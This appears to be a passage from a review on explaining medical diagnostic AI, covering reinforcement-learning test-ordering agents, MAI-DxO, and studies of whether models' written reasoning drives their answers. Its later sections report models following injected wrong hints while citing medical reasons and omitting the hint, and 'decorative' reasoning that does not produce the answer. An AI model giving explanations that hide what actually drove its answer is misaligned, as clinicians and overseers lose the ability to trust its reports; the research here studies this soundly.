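Both agents request ferritin, so both pathways read "hemoglobin, MCV, ferritin". The first agent's choice was nearly a toss-up. With rewards of +1 and −1, its gap of 0.01 amounts to half a percentage point of accuracy. The gap is also less than a quarter of the hospital agent's penalty for one more test. Retraining from a different random starting point could easily reverse the choice. The second agent's gap of 0.39 amounts to almost twenty percentage points of accuracy.

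A clinic that has run out of ferritin tests could measure C-reactive protein instead and expect to lose almost nothing if it uses the first agent, but with the second it would do better to send the sample elsewhere for ferritin testing.

*BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behavior of reinforcement learning agents, draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask "why P?" usually want to know "why P rather than Q?", and that the right answer depends on Q. For example, "Why ferritin rather than C-reactive protein?" is about the choice between two tests, while "Why ferritin rather than a diagnosis?" is about whether to continue testing at all. A pathway shows what was chosen at each step, but never the alternative to compare it with.

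The program could easily narrow this gap by saving the top few action values next to each request, since the network already calculates every value at every step. These values would need careful interpretation, because the network's estimates may be poor for actions it seldom took in training. They also wouldn't give the medical reason for choosing one action over another.

### Lupus errors

Muyama and colleagues examined the mistakes of one lupus agent, a version they had saved for its combined score. It was right for 96.57 percent of the 14,000 test patients, which leaves about 480 errors. In 130 of them the agent missed lupus, so up to 350 were false diagnoses of lupus.

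The most common pathway among the false diagnoses had only two tests. The agent diagnosed lupus after positive tests for antinuclear antibodies and antibodies against double-stranded DNA (anti-dsDNA). The pathway looks convincing because anti-dsDNA carries one of the highest weights in the official scoring system. But the two results together do not reach the required ten points, so the agent stopped before it had enough evidence.

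The dataset suggests why. Of the 50,000 synthetic patients with positive antinuclear antibodies, 34,944 (70 percent) had lupus. A positive anti-dsDNA result adds points, so it must raise that share. The agent was in effect assuming that a patient with both antibodies would have enough other findings for a lupus diagnosis, and that checking wasn't worth the penalties. The pathway looks the same as one in which the two positive tests were enough to establish the diagnosis.

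In this case the pathway does help, because a rheumatologist who knows the scoring system could see at once that two results aren't enough. The label "lupus" alone would not have shown this. The second most common pathway among the false diagnoses is harder to judge. It left out only two of the 24 items, the kidney biopsy and acute pericarditis (inflammation around the heart), which is the rarest finding in the dataset. A reader could see that the biopsy was missing, but would need the reward table to learn that it had the heaviest penalty.

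The agent missed the 130 cases mainly because it stopped too early, before requesting positive findings that would have taken these patients past ten points. The most common pathway among them contains 15 items and leaves nine unrequested. The agent was right for 97.73 percent of the patients who followed this pathway, so about one patient in 44 got a wrong diagnosis with the same pathway as the 43 who got a right one. The difference between them lay in the nine items that the agent never requested. A faithful and complete record of what the agent used can't distinguish these patients, though it could include a warning that about one in 44 is misdiagnosed.

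### Anemia errors and the authors' reply

The anemia mistakes had a different pattern. In one run with 97.19 percent accuracy, Muyama and colleagues found that every misdiagnosed patient had a value close to one of the labelling tree's cutoffs.

| Correct diagnosis | Agent's diagnosis | Average value in these patients | Cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some form of anemia (men) | No anemia | Hemoglobin 12.98 | 13 |
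| Some form of anemia (women) | No anemia | Hemoglobin 11.93 | 12 |
| Hemolytic anemia | B12 or folate deficiency | MCV 99.77 | 100 |
| Hemolytic anemia | Anemia of chronic disease | MCV 80.20 | 80 |

These averages let us estimate the agent's cutoffs, which no single pathway reveals. The team drew hemoglobin values evenly from a range, so if the agent treats every woman above some level as healthy, its errors should be spread evenly between that level and 12. An average of 11.93 then puts the agent's cutoff for women at about 11.86, and the same reasoning gives about 12.96 for men. Such even spreads would also produce the standard deviations the team reports, 0.04 and 0.01. So the agent had learned slightly lower cutoffs than the tree's, with a larger gap for women than for men.

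Muyama and colleagues reply that a hemoglobin level just under the limit doesn't usually lead to a diagnosis of anemia in practice. The hospital paper makes the same defense of its agent's errors on synthetic patients, some of whom had folate levels within about a hundredth of the cutoff. As far as hemoglobin goes, this is persuasive. Laboratories commonly report it to one decimal place, so 12.98 would reach the doctor as 13.0. (The team adds that a guideline's tree may give more false negatives than the agent. It seems to mean false positives, since here it is the agent that leaves patients undiagnosed.)

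But this reply justifies only the result, not the process that led to it. The training labels changed abruptly at 13, and the penalty for a mistake was the same at 12.98 as at 7, so training did not reward caution with borderline patients. The errors more likely occurred because a neural network approximates a sharp cutoff imperfectly. The agent also recognized every patient without anemia, including those barely above 13, so all its errors were in patients with anemia. That pattern fits a slightly misplaced cutoff better than recognition that these cases were ambiguous.

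The defense is weaker for the hemolytic patients, whose bodies destroy red cells too quickly. An MCV of 99.77 is ambiguous about whether the cells are too large, which is a good reason for a doctor to run another test. The labelling tree includes a suitable one, the count of young red cells (reticulocytes), which is high in these patients. The agent instead diagnosed 35 of them with a vitamin deficiency, which requires different treatment.

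### What MYCIN's replays lacked

Medical AI researchers had a similar argument about traces more than forty years ago. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, used several hundred if-then rules, and a doctor could interrupt any of its questions by typing WHY. One reason for this feature, given by Scott, Clancey and colleagues in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, was that they expected both experts and novices to be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions.

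Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, includes one of these exchanges. MYCIN has asked whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defenses against infection. The first WHY brings up a rule that uses the answer to decide whether the patient is immunosuppressed. The second brings up a rule that uses that conclusion to decide whether the patient has received corticosteroids. The third reaches the goal, with a rule that counts steroid use in a patient with bacterial meningitis as evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria.

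This trace is more informative than a diagnostic pathway because it links each question to a goal. Yet when Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, the explanations were of little use. The steroid rule did not explain that steroids weaken the immune response and leave patients vulnerable to bacteria that normally live in the body. Another rule prohibited prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but did not explain that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. Swartout had found the same gap in the digitalis program.

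The order of MYCIN's questions was even more misleading. Some of it reflected medical strategy that the people who wrote the rules had followed but not recorded, and some of it had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when someone had typed them in. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543. A student who looked for a medical reason for that order would have found one, but it would have been wrong. The diagnostic agent's order can be arbitrary in a similar way, because the random starting point of its training can decide between two tests that are nearly tied.

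The reasons missing from MYCIN at least existed, and one could ask the doctors who had supplied its rules, though even they often struggled to explain them. Clancey reports that physicians' justifications for rules they believed in could be so slow and tentative that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously followed. Nobody wrote the agent's 0.81 for ferritin, so there is nobody to ask about it. A hematologist can say why ferritin is a sensible test, but that doesn't explain where the number came from.

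Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) no longer regarded justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct. Many rationales for or against a rule are possible as circumstances change, so a good rationale should record what was wrong with the previous version and how people had been using it. By that standard, adding a textbook sentence to each step of a pathway would help a student but do little for someone deciding whether the agent needs changing.

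### What a decision tree adds

A decision tree also lacks medical reasons, but it provides most of the other information missing from an ordered list. For the anemic man, the labelling tree shows that an MCV above 100 led to the neutrophil test, and what would have followed if the MCV had been below 80 or in between. These other branches show that the neutrophil test came next because of the MCV result. A reader can also change any result and follow the tree to the new diagnosis.

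In the hospital study, the agent trained on synthetic patients produced pathways very close to those of the expert-defined tree. On average, it took only 0.29 edits (adding, removing or replacing one step) to turn one into the other. But the comparison covers only the routes that these patients took, so it doesn't show that the agent and the tree would still agree if one patient's results were different. It is therefore not enough to conclude that the agent had learned the tree or that one can read the tree in its place.

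Trees also have drawbacks. The tree trained on the hospital records averaged 10.7 steps per patient, compared with 3.2 for the agent, and few doctors would want to follow that many steps. Researchers can also fit a small tree to imitate an agent, but readers then need to know how closely the tree matches the agent.

### How to test whether a pathway is faithful

Since the agent is a program, anyone who has it can experiment on it. The simplest test changes one result. Take the anemic man's final state $s$, replace the MCV of 103.4 with 95 to make a new state $s'$, and compare

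$$\arg\max_a Q(s,a) \quad \text{with} \quad \arg\max_a Q(s',a)$$

that is, the agent's preferred action before and after. If it still diagnoses B12 or folate deficiency, cell size wasn't driving the diagnosis, whatever the pathway suggests. Moving the MCV up in small steps from 90 to 110 would show exactly where the agent's cutoff lies. This is quick, because Muyama and colleagues' anemia agent takes less than a thousandth of a second to produce a whole pathway.

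Removing a result is just as easy, since the agent already has a code for "not requested". To remove part of an image, researchers have to cover it with gray or blur it, which produces pictures unlike anything in training. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports the objection that a model may then do worse because the input is strange rather than because the missing part was important. A milder version of this problem applies here, since an agent that always requests MCV before neutrophils was never trained on a patient with a neutrophil count and no MCV. Some edits also create impossible patients. In the anemia data, the team calculated hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, from hemoglobin, so one cannot rise without the other.

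Another approach tests whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person studies one case with its output and explanation, then predicts what the model would do if the input were slightly different. A finished pathway makes the forward version trivial because its last line is the diagnosis, so the tester has to truncate the pathway. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes this restriction, since some users need an explanation to include the next action. The counterfactual version suits pathways better. A tester could show a hematologist the man's full pathway and ask what the agent would have done if his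 MCV had been 95.

The hematologist might well answer correctly from medical training alone, so the test needs a comparison without the pathway. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) used such a comparison. Its 29 participants predicted an agent's next move first without an explanation and then with several kinds of explanation, including a plain written version of a decision path. Replacing the human reader with a language model is cheaper but less reliable, because the model can also predict the output without using the explanation.

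A tester can also force the agent to take the action it rejected. In the invented example, the tester would make the first agent request C-reactive protein, let it continue from there, and count its correct diagnoses over many patients. If the action values were sound, accuracy should hardly change. This test is straightforward on synthetic patients, but hospital records may not contain the result of the rejected test.

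### What such tests have found elsewhere

Most of the evidence comes from agents that play video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps, which show feature scores as bright patches on the screen. In 40 of them, the researchers used the map to explain what the agent had learned. Only three of the 46 claims had any further experimental support.

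The team then ran its own experiments. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known claim is that trained agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim for it. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel. The claim implies that this bright patch should move with the tunnel, but it didn't when Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. Altering the score in four different ways harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the maps hardly changed. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

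A pathway is stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the agent certainly had the listed results and no others. But people's interpretations of a pathway are still hypotheses, as they are for a saliency map. The claim that the agent "checked neutrophils to separate B12 deficiency from unspecified anemia" needs the same sort of experiment as the saliency-map claim that an agent "is aiming at the tunnel". Muyama and colleagues' error analysis comes closest to such an experiment, but it compares patients who happened to have different values rather than changing a value and running the agent again.

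Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested written explanations of three agents trained to play Crafter, a survival game. One agent sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided fighting. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of the form "if this changed, the agent would do that". A program then made the change and ran the agent. A display of standard explanation tools scored 0.20, and a language model that explained the agent without tools scored 0.14. The score rose to 0.46 when a language model had the tools and also checked each claim by editing the game state before finalizing its explanation. When it was asked to reflect on its draft and rewrite it without experiments, the score was 0.18. Nearly all the language models' explanations were fluent, so fluency did not show which ones were right. Each explanation was tested on predictions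 drawn from its own claims, so the scores are not percentages of true statements. No human readers took part.

Their results on ordinary data tables, one of them about diabetes, are a warning for medicine. The language model that had no access to the classifier got the best score, 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5. It could use general knowledge of the subject to predict what a sensible classifier would do. When Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each table and retrained the classifiers, this advantage disappeared. A hematologist reading anemia pathways has much the same advantage. A fair test would concentrate on patients for whom the agent departs from the textbook, such as a woman with a hemoglobin of 11.9, whom the agent would probably call healthy.

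Even a good score leaves some doubt, because nobody has an independent account of how a trained network works. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, regard this as the central obstacle. They rebuilt a 1970s game console in a form that lets researchers try explanation methods on a complex machine whose workings are fully known, though so far they have shown only that this is feasible. The decision tree behind the labels in the synthetic anemia data is also known, but it doesn't show how the agent reaches its diagnoses, since the agent could match nearly all the labels by some other rule.

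*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. The measures differ in which cases they compare, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results. Calling an explanation faithful therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

None of this work involved diagnosis by an agent that orders tests. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games, where controlled studies found that the methods improved users' understanding. These methods would be easier to apply to the anemia agent than to most of those games, because its entire input is 17 numbers, each with a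 medical meaning, and anyone with the trained network could change them one at a time.

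## Pathways written by language models, and whether their stated reasons drive the diagnosis

A language model that orders tests can write out why it orders them. It might note that ferritin would distinguish iron deficiency from the anemia of chronic disease, request ferritin, and then explain the result. Researchers call this a chain of thought. It could fill the largest gap in the anemia agent's pathway, which includes no reasons. The written reasons explain the diagnosis only if they, or the evidence they cite, helped produce it, and a model can write a sound medical reason for a step it would have taken anyway.

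### What a language model starts with

A language model starts with a description of the patient and medical knowledge from its training text, whereas the anemia agent starts with a blank record. Two sentences about a young woman with a swollen, bleeding throat that antibiotics did not help may be enough for the model to settle on a diagnosis. If it then orders five tests and gives the diagnosis it would have given at the start, the pathway looks the same as one in which the test results led to the diagnosis.

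The guarantee from the previous section, that no patient data outside the list could have affected the outcome, is weaker for language models. The list has to include everything in the model's input: the opening description, the instructions and the model's own earlier text. Even then, the same input can produce different pathways, because these systems usually generate text partly at random.

Castagnari and colleagues' 2024 anemia experiments were an early version of this approach. Newer systems work on much harder cases and choose from any test a doctor could order.

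### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, described Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, along with a benchmark for testing it. The benchmark, SDBench, consists of 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case runs as follows:

1. The system receives two or three sentences about the patient.
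2. It asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.
3. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, answers from the full case file. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results.
4. When the system gives its diagnosis, another model grades it from 1 to 5 against the published one. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would stay largely the same.
5. A program adds up the cost, at $300 per doctor's visit plus the price of each test at a large American health system.

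The Gatekeeper also invents results. The published cases don't include every test that a doctor might reasonably order, and the team first had the Gatekeeper reply "Not Available" to requests for missing tests. Those replies gave a clue by showing which requests were off the path that the original doctors took. The Gatekeeper now makes up a result that fits the rest of the case and doesn't mark it as invented. It can see the final diagnosis when it does this. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave the diagnosis away.

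MAI-DxO is one language model playing five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, "Dr. Stewardship" argues for cheaper tests, and "Dr. Checklist" checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a written debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. Because the debate is written, a reader can follow much of how the panel weighs each test's value against its cost.

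The team ran most of its tests with OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025:

| Who made the diagnosis | % correct | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |
| Physicians (on the 56 newest cases only) | 19.9 | $2,963 |

The 21 physicians were generalists who were not allowed to use search engines or reference works, so their score is a poor guide to what a hospital would achieve. Comparing the panel with o3 alone is more informative about pathways. Without a budget, the panel cut costs by about 40 percent, a statistically significant reduction. It also raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points, but that gain was not significant. With weaker models, the gain in accuracy was larger and significant.

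A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. On the 56 newest cases, MAI-DxO was right 83.9 percent of the time whether it made its requests one by one or in batches. Making them one by one cost less, $3,991 instead of $5,084, because it could react to each result before choosing the next test.

Nori and colleagues kept those 56 cases hidden until they had finished designing the system, and most of the cases were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the others, so it probably was not reproducing published answers. It could still have used more general prior knowledge to guess the right disease from the opening sentences alone.

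### One woman's transcript

Nori and colleagues printed MAI-DxO's exchange with the Gatekeeper about a 63-year-old woman who was short of breath and had swollen legs. Scans had shown thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and large blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, the panel ranked three explanations:

| Rank | Before the blood tests | After the blood tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
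| 1 | IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that scars organs | Erdheim-Chester disease |
| 2 | Erdheim-Chester disease, in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in tissue | Lymphoma |
| 3 | Lymphoma | IgG4-related disease |

The panel named serum IgG4 as the decisive test, because a high level would strongly support the leading diagnosis, IgG4-related disease, and the test is cheap. The level was 62, inside the normal range of 4 to 86, so the panel moved IgG4-related disease to last place. It then ordered a biopsy, leg X-rays and a genetic test. It stated which biopsy finding would prove Erdheim-Chester disease and noted that signs of lymphoma would change the ranking.

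This is far more informative than "hemoglobin, MCV, neutrophils". The text includes the alternatives at each step, a reason for preferring one test to another, and a prediction of what different results would have meant. The ranking also changed in the direction the stated reason implied, which is some evidence that the reason influenced it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a blood count and two measures of inflammation arrived together with the IgG4 level. Rerunning the case with a high IgG4 level would test whether the normal one caused the change.

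The Gatekeeper also invented the IgG4 level, the biopsy and the X-rays. The biopsy showed the exact cell pattern that the panel had said would prove Erdheim-Chester disease. Real results are often borderline or contradictory. A model that writes results to fit a known case may well produce tidier ones, which make the reasoning look tidier too.

Nori and colleagues used the transcripts to explain why the panel beat o3 alone. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel raised the possibility of a poison in the first round, asked about hand sanitizer, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795. The team credits Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with such successes, but that conclusion comes from reading what the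 model wrote under those names. Rerunning the cases without Dr. Challenger would test it.

### The results in *Science*

The work appeared in *Science* in October 2026 with new comparisons. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of the journal cases, against 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent. Physicians without reference materials scored 22 percent on the journal cases, according to 박's report for the Korean news site iNews24, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026).

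These results address some objections to the earlier version. Doctors scored 14 points higher when they could look things up, but their score was still far below the AI system's. The emergency cases matter because the journal cases included no healthy patients or patients with harmless complaints. However, the physicians were still generalists, and a hospital would send many of the journal cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients.

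*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Reuters, 2026) reports, based on an interview with the research leaders, that the system updates its working hypotheses and plans throughout. The transcripts fit that description, but the 83 percent score doesn't confirm it, because a system that guessed the disease from the opening sentences and then collected supporting evidence could get the same score.

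### Good reasoning and missing tests

A model's requests for information can themselves be the weak point. In July 2026, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues tested 32 language models on 20 complex cases of blood cancer (*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*). Their test, OncoRounds, follows each patient through three rounds: a first outpatient visit, the first week in the hospital, and planning for long-term treatment. In each round the model requests information one item at a time, then gives a diagnosis, the alternatives it considered and a treatment plan.

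The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an overall accuracy of 68.1 percent across all three parts of the answer, and the average was 56.3 percent. The models did best on the diagnosis itself (66.6 percent on average) and worst on weighing the alternatives (43.6 percent). Rao and colleagues found a similar gap between final and differential diagnosis in a study described in HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

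| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of the available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Average score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |

In the last round, several models requested one or two items and then answered without reading the molecular results, which determine the exact subtype of the cancer and often the treatment. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69.

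Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem is that they fail to seek information, not that they lack medical knowledge. The correlation supports this but can't establish it, since better models may both ask for more information and interpret it better. A more direct test would be to give the models the results they failed to request and see whether their scores rise. The last round also required more precise answers. In one case of acute myeloid leukemia, models got only partial credit because they named the disease without its full classification.

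Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6 percent) were still not fully right in the last round. Of 307 that were correct, 151 (49.2 percent) stayed correct. Mistakes therefore persisted at about 1.3 times the rate of correct diagnoses. Braitsch and colleagues put it at nearly twice the rate, which their figures don't support. Correction rates varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its first-round mistakes, and Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

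The written reasoning scored well. Seventeen of the models provided their full reasoning, which the team rated with a rubric designed for judging clinicians' reasoning. The average score was 8.2 out of 10, and 91.1 percent of the texts got at least six, a threshold that earlier researchers had proposed for high quality.

The paper's abstract says that reasoning quality "decorrelated from accuracy", but the results section reports a positive correlation of 0.56 across the 17 models (p = 0.02), so models with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate. The abstract may be referring to changes within cases, where most models' reasoning scores rose slightly between the first and last rounds while their accuracy fell. Either way, "decorrelated" is too strong. A correlation of 0.56 means that reasoning quality accounts for about a third of the variation in accuracy between models, which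 leaves room for exceptions such as GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 8.9 for reasoning but only 56.4 percent for accuracy.

The rubric measures whether the reasoning is plausible, not whether it influenced the answer. It is also a poor indicator of wrong answers. The team found identifiable errors in 8.8 percent of the reasoning texts, yet only 41.6 percent of the last-round diagnoses across all 32 models were fully correct. The model's list of requests is more informative here than its prose. A hematologist can see from the list that the model never requested the molecular panel, however persuasive its reasoning.

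### Removing the evidence that a model cites

Researchers have to interfere with a model's stated reasons to find out whether they affect its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, published in March 2026, reports three such experiments on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

In the first, the model answered each question and gave up to five reasoning steps, each of which had to include an exact quotation from the question. The team then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. One question describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large bubbles inside his white blood cells. A model might quote "silver hair" as a reason for diagnosing Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited disorder. If its answer changes when "silver hair"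 is blacked out, the team counts that step as causal.

Only about 10 percent of the steps were causal by this measure. That sounds damning, but the example shows why it may not be. Silver hair, light skin and the bubbles all point to the same syndrome, so a doctor who had used all of them would keep the diagnosis after losing any one. Exam questions are full of such overlapping clues. The team acknowledges that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence. (The experiment also removed evidence from the question, not sentences from the reasoning, so it tests whether the cited facts mattered and says little about whether the writing did.)

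The paper also makes the misleading claim that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. This claim compares the share of right answers that a removal spoiled with the share of wrong answers that it corrected. ChatGPT had 92 right answers and only eight wrong ones. Its published scores imply that a removal spoiled about 5 percent of the right answers and corrected about a third of the wrong ones. Because 5 percent of 92 is more than a third of eight, removals did more harm than good overall. This is why average accuracy fell for all three models, by between one and five points.

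The second experiment tested for a bias that earlier researchers had found in older models. The team showed each model three sample questions whose correct answer was always B, then a question with a different correct answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1 or 2 percent of the time, so there was no hidden influence for their explanations to omit.

In the third experiment the team added a line to the question, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT followed it 74 percent of the time, Claude 80 percent and Gemini 85 percent. Accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two almost never did.

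This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the overlapping clues in exam questions can't explain it. Only the hint had changed, yet most of the answers reversed, and the models usually gave medical reasons for the new answer instead of mentioning the hint. An explicit hint is artificial, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as an instruction. But hospital records contain natural equivalents. A referral letter that says "probable iron deficiency" might affect a diagnosis in the same way, and the model's stated reasons might mention only the blood results.

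The team also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. These ratings measure plausibility and don't show whether the models' stated reasons produced their answers.

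### Editing the question and the reasoning

A larger study from August 2026, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions and changed both the questions and the reasoning. When asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning and answered acetazolamide. After the team changed "acute" to "chronic", the model's new reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and its answer was the same.

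The main result comes from edits of this kind, which reversed the severity of a condition, negated a symptom, or changed the patient's age or sex. For the 11 models whose reasoning the team could read, it recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed. The published percentages fill in the whole table:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
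| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues emphasize the 72.9 percent of cases in which neither the reasoning nor the answer responded to the edit. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. Leaving the edit out of the reasoning may also have been justified, for example if a patient's age had no bearing on the choice of drug. The mountain sickness case is worse than an omission, because the model described a different question from the one it was given.

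The 16.6 percent is smaller but clearer, because in these cases the edit changed the answer and the reasoning never mentioned the edit. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the team set the models to choose the most probable word every time. Nearly half of these cases came from Meditron-7B, whose reasoning often broke down altogether, and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

Another test changed the reasoning but not the question. The team cut the text short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a key word or inserted a neutral sentence, and then had the model continue from the altered version. The median change in accuracy across all 14 models was about zero. The team also tested nine general and medical models with and without written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning did not improve accuracy overall, and the median difference was 0.4 points in favor of answering directly.

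These results are good evidence that the reasoning was not producing the answers to these questions. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that the text does not drive the answer. They don't claim that the text misdescribes the process, and a reader might still use it to check the answer.

It is unclear how far the finding extends to current diagnostic systems. Most of the 14 models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and all are well behind today's most capable models. The team recorded only the answers from the three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the table doesn't cover them. And if models can answer exam questions just as well without writing anything first, those questions are a poor test of whether written reasoning can affect the answer.

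The unexplained changes can be harmful. The clinicians also reviewed 75 cases in which an edit had changed the answer, and both judged the new answer harmful in ten. In one of those ten, the model stopped treating a patient with signs of sepsis as urgent after the team changed a demographic detail.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

Developers of medical AI often rely on written reasoning anyway. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that featured chain of thought, to see whether each paper's central claims depend on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The claims did in 21.7 percent of all the papers and in 14 of the 35 medical papers (40 percent). GPT-4o did the first sorting, and the researchers checked the medical papers by hand. With only 35 medical papers, the true rate could be anywhere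 from about a quarter to somewhat over half, but even at a quarter, many papers would be relying on an untested assumption.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for calling a chain of thought faithful:

- Each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer.
- The answer really depends on the reasoning and is not a conclusion the model reached some other way and then defended.
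- The reasoning includes every critical cause of the answer.
- The reasoning follows appropriate standards, such as logic. (They relax this one, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.)

They don't expect this to happen by default, because a language model computes many things in parallel and then has to produce one line of text. They cite an experiment in which other researchers traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. One part of the network used something like a memorized table of sums of nearby numbers. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct method of addition but leaves out the table.

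In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) respond to an earlier version of the paper. They argue that much of the evidence for unfaithfulness comes from tests with hints, and that these tests confuse explanations that misstate what happened with explanations that are accurate but incomplete. Any short text has to leave out most of the computation, so failing to mention a hint may be only an omission.

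They first repeated the usual test on three small models with general knowledge and science questions. At least 80 percent of the explanations failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to those same explanations. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had been contributing something. This happened in more than 20 percent of cases in many of the settings and in 60 percent in one of them. So some explanations that concealed the hint were still helping to produce the answer. (Xu and colleagues found almost no effect from altering the reasoning, but they left most of the text in place and measured average accuracy, which can stay level while individual answers change.)

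Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. For each question they generated 128 responses and kept the $n$ that had switched to the hinted answer. If $c$ of these mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen responses does so is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When the hint took the form of a Stanford professor's opinion, this probability rose to nearly 0.9 for one model at $k$ = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. The researchers take the increase as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than false.

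For a doctor, the result is less reassuring than it sounds. If every response had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, the probability of at least one mention in 16 would already be

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A doctor usually reads one explanation, which at that rate would omit the decisive influence about seven times out of eight. The increase also occurred only when the hint came from the professor. More attempts made hardly any difference when the hint was in hidden formatting data or in black squares marking an answer. By Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, the explanations in those cases look unfaithful.

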